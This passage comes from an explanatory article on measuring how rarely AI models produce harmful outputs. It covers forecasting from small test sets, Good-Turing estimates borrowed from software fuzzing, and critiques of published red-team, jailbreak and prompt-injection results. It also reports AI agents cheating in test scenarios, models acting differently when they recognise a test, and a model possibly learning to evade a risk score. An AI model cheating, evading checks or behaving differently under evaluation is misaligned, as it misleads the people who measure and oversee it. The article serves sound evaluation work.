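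These figures overstate the typical error, since each comes from the deployment size where that model's forecast did worst. A test set of 44 prompts is also very small, and an offensive first word is a crude measure of harm. But the test and deployment prompts were drawn at random from the same collection, so large underestimates occurred even though Anthropic's main assumption was met.

The error can also change direction. A separate analysis of one Qwen3 model used a similar score and ten times as many deployment prompts as test prompts. Its forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. Forecasts of most of the other quantities that Schwarzer and Niekum measured on WildChat, such as reply length, were also too high on average. An evaluator therefore can't correct the forecast by always adding the same margin.

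### Training a model to be easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that the forecasting line fits. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest risks in the large set from the small one, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

The method was tested on a model whose instructions contained a secret password it was never to reveal. Each user prompt was an attempt to extract the password, and a few used a rare and especially effective kind of attack. On passwords left out of training, the method cut the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold and made leaks much less likely.

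A model can become more predictable by becoming less safe. In one run without safeguards, the forecast improved, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks any adjustment aimed at raising a prompt's risk.

Training against a risk score can also make the score misleading. The score here covered only the first word of the reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password further into the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked thousands of longer replies from a larger trained model and found no leaks, but other kinds of evasion might be harder to spot.

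The first attempts with the toxic prompts damaged the models so badly that they answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version kept nearly all ordinary answers normal and cut the squared error to about a third. The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than the leading commercial models probably have.

### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

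A missing kind of prompt would matter less if the evaluator knew how much of real use the test had missed. A method by Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good can estimate this. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, it grew out of their work on breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher. The Good-Turing estimate is:

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of failures so far

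Suppose an evaluator in the running example reviews 28 million random conversations, finds 200 failures, and sorts them by kind. If 30 kinds occur exactly once, then about 30/200, or 15%, of future failures should be of kinds not yet seen. At 71 failures a day, that is about 11 a day.

This works because, if the failures are independent random draws, the next failure is like one set aside at random from the 200. Thirty of the 200 are the only one of their kind, so a failure set aside at random has a 15% chance of having no match among the other 199. The next failure therefore also has about a 15% chance of being a new kind.

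An evaluator can apply the same formula to all test prompts, not just those that cause failures. If 50 of 1,000 randomly drawn test prompts are each the only one of their kind, about 5% of prompts in use belong to kinds missing from the test. This estimate is a useful warning about Anthropic's forecast, but it doesn't measure how risky the missing prompts are.

The estimate depends on how finely the evaluator sorts attacks into kinds. If the evaluator treats all role-play attacks as one kind, fewer kinds appear only once, so the estimate is lower than if each character counts as a separate kind. The evaluator should therefore define the kinds before counting.

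The formula usually fails on a red team's record because the team didn't draw its failures at random. If the 200 failures belonged to 60 kinds and the team discarded duplicates, 60 failures would remain, each the only one of its kind, and the formula would predict that every future failure will be of a new kind, regardless of the true rate. If the team instead kept the duplicates and repeated one known attack until it had 800 more successes, the estimate would fall to 30/1,000, or 3%, although the team had discovered nothing new.

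### Lessons from software fuzzing

Software testers face the same problem in fuzzing, where a tool runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for bugs. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares this to an ecologist sampling insects in a rainforest. Each input is like an insect, and its species might be the path it takes through the program's code. Böhme hypothesizes that the rare species already found provide information about those still undiscovered.

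The Good-Turing estimate can be used even when no test has failed. The first input to expose a bug would show a new kind of behavior, so the next input is at least as likely to show a new kind of behavior as it is to expose a bug. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore treats the Good-Turing estimate of the chance of new behavior as an upper limit on the chance that the next input will expose a bug.

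For a random sample of chatbot conversations, the Good-Turing limit on the failure rate is usually less useful than the rule of three. If 1,000 conversations contain no failures but include 40 kinds of behavior that each occurred only once, Good-Turing gives a limit of 4%, while the rule of three gives 0.3%.

The Good-Turing formula also overestimates when one test reveals many new things at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of 100 runs of a program in which 1,021 pieces of code ran exactly once, most of them in a single long run. The formula divides 1,021 by 100 and gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such piece. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. On real programs, their method's median error was a fifth of Good-Turing's. An evaluator whose conversations can each contain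 several kinds of failure should likewise count the conversations that contain at least one kind seen only once.

Fuzzers that learn as they run pose a harder problem, and they resemble a red team more closely. Many create new inputs by altering earlier ones that reached new code, so the distribution of inputs changes during the test. Böhme tested the estimates on AFL, a popular fuzzer of this type, running it on six programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate, and their bias shrank as the tests went on.

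In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) later found that estimates designed for random testing substantially understate the remaining risk when the fuzzer adapts. These estimates are calculated as if the chance of finding a particular bug stayed constant, but it rises as the fuzzer learns. An engineer who relied on such an estimate might stop a campaign that would need to be orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

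A red team's chance of success can rise in the same way. If one tester gets a partial answer from the model through role-play, the others can build on it and find new kinds of failure faster than the team's earlier results would suggest. This adaptation can make the Good-Turing estimate too low, while discarding duplicates makes it too high, and the two errors won't necessarily cancel.

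## Stating the result and judging a published claim

A failure rate means little unless readers also know what the evaluator counted and where the tests came from. A sound statement of one contains:

- the harmful output, and the unit in which the evaluator counted it
- the model and its filters, the population of use and the dates
- how the evaluator chose the prompts
- the number of independent tests and the number of failures
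- the grader's error rates
- the interval
- the assumption that connects the tests to deployment

### Three statements about the running example

A report on the red team's 1,000 attacks could read:

> In June, a red team sent 1,000 separately written attacks, once each, to the model without its filters. Human reviewers confirmed 50 harmful outputs. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the success rate of attacks like these is 3.7% to 6.5%. The team sampled no public conversations, so this is not an estimate of the deployed rate.

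From this, the developer can say that the model can fail and how often it fails against this team. The developer could also compare the model with another that faced the same 1,000 attacks.

A random sample supports a different statement:

> A computer drew 422,000 of the service's 300 million June conversations at random, each with an equal chance. A grader that catches at least 90% of harmful outputs screened them, and people confirmed three failures. The failure rate in June was between 1.5 and 23 per million conversations (95% interval). Applying this rate to July assumes that the model, its users and its attackers stay much the same.

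The upper limit would be 21 per million if the grader missed nothing, and dividing by 0.9 raises it to 23. This statement estimates the deployed rate, so the developer can say that June had between about 440 and 6,900 failures. The true number is about 2,130. The statement gives almost no information about what causes the failures, because the sample contains only three failures.

The statement for a stratified sample is longer because it has to describe each stratum:

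> A classifier sorted June's conversations into attacks (0.01%), plain harmful requests (0.1%) and ordinary requests (99.89%). A grader screened random samples of 1,000, 5,000 and 3 million conversations from these groups, respectively, and people confirmed 50, 10 and 0 failures. Weighting each group's failure rate by its share of conversations gives an overall rate for June of between 5.2 and 9.8 failures per million conversations, with at least 90% confidence, if the grader missed no failures.

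The two risky groups contribute 7 per million, give or take 1.8, and the ordinary requests contribute between 0 and 1 per million. Each interval has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence in their sum is at least 90%. This gives a much narrower range for the deployed rate than the random sample does.

The separate counts are essential because if a developer reported only the totals, 60 failures in 3,006,000 tests, readers would estimate a rate of 20 per million, which is nearly three times too high.

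### Kaur's template and table of claims

Kaur proposes a 22-field reporting template for red-team tests that find no failures. A laboratory would fill it in once for each model and category of harm. Many fields record basic facts about the test, such as what counts as a trial, the exact number of trials and failures, and the number of answers per prompt. Others help readers judge how strong the evidence is, including the correlation between related prompts, the smallest difference the test was designed to detect, and how often the same procedure succeeds against a model known to be unsafe and against an acceptable one.

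The template also covers how much the test prompts differ from each kind of real use, and whether the results hold for rewordings and for new families of attack. In the last field, the laboratory states whether the harm is probably too rare for any feasible test to detect. If it is, Kaur wants the laboratory to state that clean tests can't certify the model, and to name the other evidence it relies on. The template lacks a field for the grader's error rates, which is a gap because even a small false positive rate can badly distort a rare-event estimate.

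Kaur's table of claims gives the number of clean, independent tests each kind of claim requires. Each column is a failure rate that an evaluator might want to rule out, and the rows about odds compare that rate with a rate half as high.

| What the clean result supports | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some upper bound on the rate | any number | any number | any number | any number |
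| Odds move 2 to 1 toward the safer rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model this bad would pass at most 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds move 10 to 1 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds move 100 to 1 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items. A clean result on it could support every claim in the first column, the top two in the second, and only an upper bound in the later columns. Kaur takes 100,000 tests as a practical ceiling, which would support only the upper bound at 1 in 100,000. That ceiling seems too low for a large developer with an automated grader, since OpenAI's study of its own traffic used about 1.3 million conversations.

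The table applies only to the mix of prompts in the test, so even if a million attack prompts produced no harmful outputs, that result would not put an upper bound on the rate in deployment.

Laboratories already hold the counts that Kaur's template requires, but Kaur's claim that they hold all the required data is less true of some other fields, as the paper's list of limitations shows. Measuring how often a procedure succeeds against an acceptable model requires first establishing that a model is acceptable. Kaur's fallback is to use an upper limit for that success rate, which errs on the side of caution. The distance between test prompts and real attacks is also hard to measure without access to a developer's logs.

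Even the counts have been rare. In a preliminary review of nine documents about models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dated from 2023 to May 2025, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact numerator and denominator for a rate of harmful outputs, presumably the Claude 2 figure of four prompts in 328. None of the documents gave the information about correlation that a reader needs to interpret such a count.

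### Anthropic: no critical jailbreak found

The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes the sentence "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1." The event being counted is a successful attack of the worst kind, and the count is zero. Fable 5.1 is the version for general use and has extra safeguards, so the claim applies to the model with those safeguards, not to the underlying model alone.

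Each observation here is an attempt to find such a jailbreak, so the natural unit is a whole campaign. If three independent campaigns had failed, the 95% upper bound on a similar campaign's chance of success would be 63%. After 30 failed campaigns, it would be 9.5%. A reader needs to know how many separate teams tried, for how long, and whether they could break a weaker model. With those details, the claim could be good evidence that critical jailbreaks are hard to find. It still wouldn't give the rate of harmful outputs in deployment, which also depends on how many people attack the model and on less severe failures.

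An earlier Anthropic card, from February 2026, is informative because it gives actual numbers for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads while doing a task. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt against an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

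If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would reach 78.6% after about eight attempts, not 200. So some targets must be much harder to breach than others, or later attempts must have closely resembled earlier ones. Neither percentage is a deployed rate, because both assume an attack is under way. To estimate the deployed rate, a developer would also need to know how often the agent meets such attacks in ordinary work and how many attempts attackers get.

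### OpenAI: 34 flags in 54,218 coding tasks

OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6 Astra gives both the number of flagged replies and the total. In the simulated coding tasks, the grader flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of 54,218 replies. That is 6.3 per 10,000, with a 95% interval of 4.3 to 8.8 if the tasks were independent.

Because the tasks came from real sessions, the number is a better guide to ordinary coding than one from a set of attacks would be. But the sessions came from OpenAI's own employees, so the number supports a claim about work like theirs and a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks.

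To judge the claim further, a reader would need the grader's false positive rate on these tasks. If it were one in 2,000, about 27 of the 34 flags would be false. A reader would also need to know how many of the tasks came from the same person or project, since shared sources could widen the interval considerably.

In its safety overview, OpenAI also states that Astra responds more safely than Sol to challenging requests drawn from production and from human red-teaming. This may well be true of those requests, but it is weak evidence that the rate of harmful outputs fell in deployment, because such prompts predicted deployment changes poorly in OpenAI's own study.

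### Gray Swan: 1.4% for chemical weapons

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan. In early December 2026 it gave GPT-6.2 Astra a chemical misuse score of 1.4%, meaning the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. Gray Swan takes its test attacks from public competitions in which it pays people to break models.

The score measures how well the model withstands attacks from skilled and motivated people. To calculate how much such attacks add to the deployed rate, we would also need to estimate how often users attack the model this way. If their attempts worked as often as Gray Swan's, 1,000 attempts a day would cause 14 failures a day, and ten a day would cause about one a week.

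The tracker's front page gives the 1.4% without the number of attacks or an interval, so readers can't tell how precise it is. If the attacks were independent, 7 successes in 500 would give a 95% interval of 0.6% to 2.9%, which includes the 2.3% that Gray Swan reports for GPT-6.2 Sol. With 70 successes in 5,000, the interval would be 1.1% to 1.8%, which excludes the 2.3%.

For its competitions, Gray Swan does report counts, with 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts (2.8%), where an attempt is a single message. Treating the messages as independent would give a margin of error of about 0.013 percentage points. That is far too small, because only 4,508 people sent the messages and each person's messages depend on the ones before. If the outcomes of the same person's messages had a correlation of 0.1, the margin would be about 11 times wider, given an average of 1,264 messages per person.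 The 2.8% is also an average over models that differ widely. In the November competition, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the hardest model to break to 11.4% for the easiest.

The tracker's cheating score has a different problem. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. If each scenario had only one variant, each model would have 125 runs, and its average would be a multiple of 0.8%. GPT-6.2 Sol's average is 1.1%, which is not a multiple of 0.8%, so some scenarios must have more than one variant.

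More runs don't make the scenarios resemble real work. An average of 0.8% across 25 scenarios could mean that a model cheats 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. The deployed rate would then be 2% if tasks like that one made up 10% of real use, but 0.02% if they made up 0.1%.

### Signs of an unsupported claim

The clearest sign of an overstated claim is a report of no failures that omits the number of tests. "No harmful outputs" could describe ten prompts or ten million, and the upper bounds on the failure rate differ by a factor of nearly a million. Even when the number is given, the claim may extend to settings that weren't tested. OpenAI revised its GPT-6 Astra report in September to state that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

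Another sign is a comparison between success rates on different prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such a comparison is fair only if the two rates estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and each rate validly measures its own quantity. If either condition fails, a larger sample won't fix the comparison.

Readers can easily overlook a change in the test. According to *Section 8*, a summary of part of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of requests that broke the rules, 1.4 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.6. The summary also lists changes in the test since earlier cards, including a new category for illegal and controlled substances. If Anthropic didn't rerun Opus 4.6 on the new version, part of the gap could come from the change in questions. A new category that made up a tenth of the prompts and had a 15% failure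 rate would account for all of it.

Readers should also be wary when a developer reports that a model recognized its tests but not how this changed the results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this criticism of the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic found that in 43% of its automated audits, the model treated the situation as a test in a way that shaped a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In cheema's reading, the card gives little idea of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers need to know both the direction and the size of the effect to adjust the measured rates.

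Reporting the number of runs lets readers check a set of percentages. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which ran each model 475 times on cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%, which correspond to 67, 54 and 43 runs. The gap between the two GPT models is 1.3 times its standard deviation, so it could easily be chance. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude is 2.4 times its standard deviation, which is harder to attribute to chance, although both comparisons would be weaker if the runs included repeats of the same tasks.

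### What developers can publish without the prompts

Testers have good reasons to keep their prompts secret. A prompt that gets a model to give weapon instructions would help attackers, and real conversations can contain private details even with the names removed. Published prompts can also end up in a model's training data, which is why Gray Swan keeps its test items private.

A developer can still publish the number of tests, the number of failures, the sampling method and the grader's error rates without revealing any prompts. It could also publish a table with one row for each attack template, labeled only by number, showing how many prompts used the template and how many of those succeeded. Outsiders could then calculate the correlation within templates and correct the interval without seeing the templates.

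Some checks require seeing the prompts, such as whether they resemble real attacks or whether the grader applied the definition correctly. For these, Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold test sets under controlled access, and that outside evaluators judge whether a test's design can support the claim. Kaur also wants laboratories to register the harms, the sampling method and the decision criteria before they see the results, much as OpenAI did with its forecasts for GPT-5.4.
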